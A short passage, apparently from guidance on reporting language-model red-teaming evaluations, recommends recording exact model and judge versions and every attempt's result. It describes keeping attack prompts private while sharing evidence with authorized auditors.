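The report should give the exact versions of the models and the judge, and the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that readers often can't correct a flawed comparison without such records. The harmful answers can stay private. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts from the public but keep the evidence for authorized auditors and trusted researchers to check.
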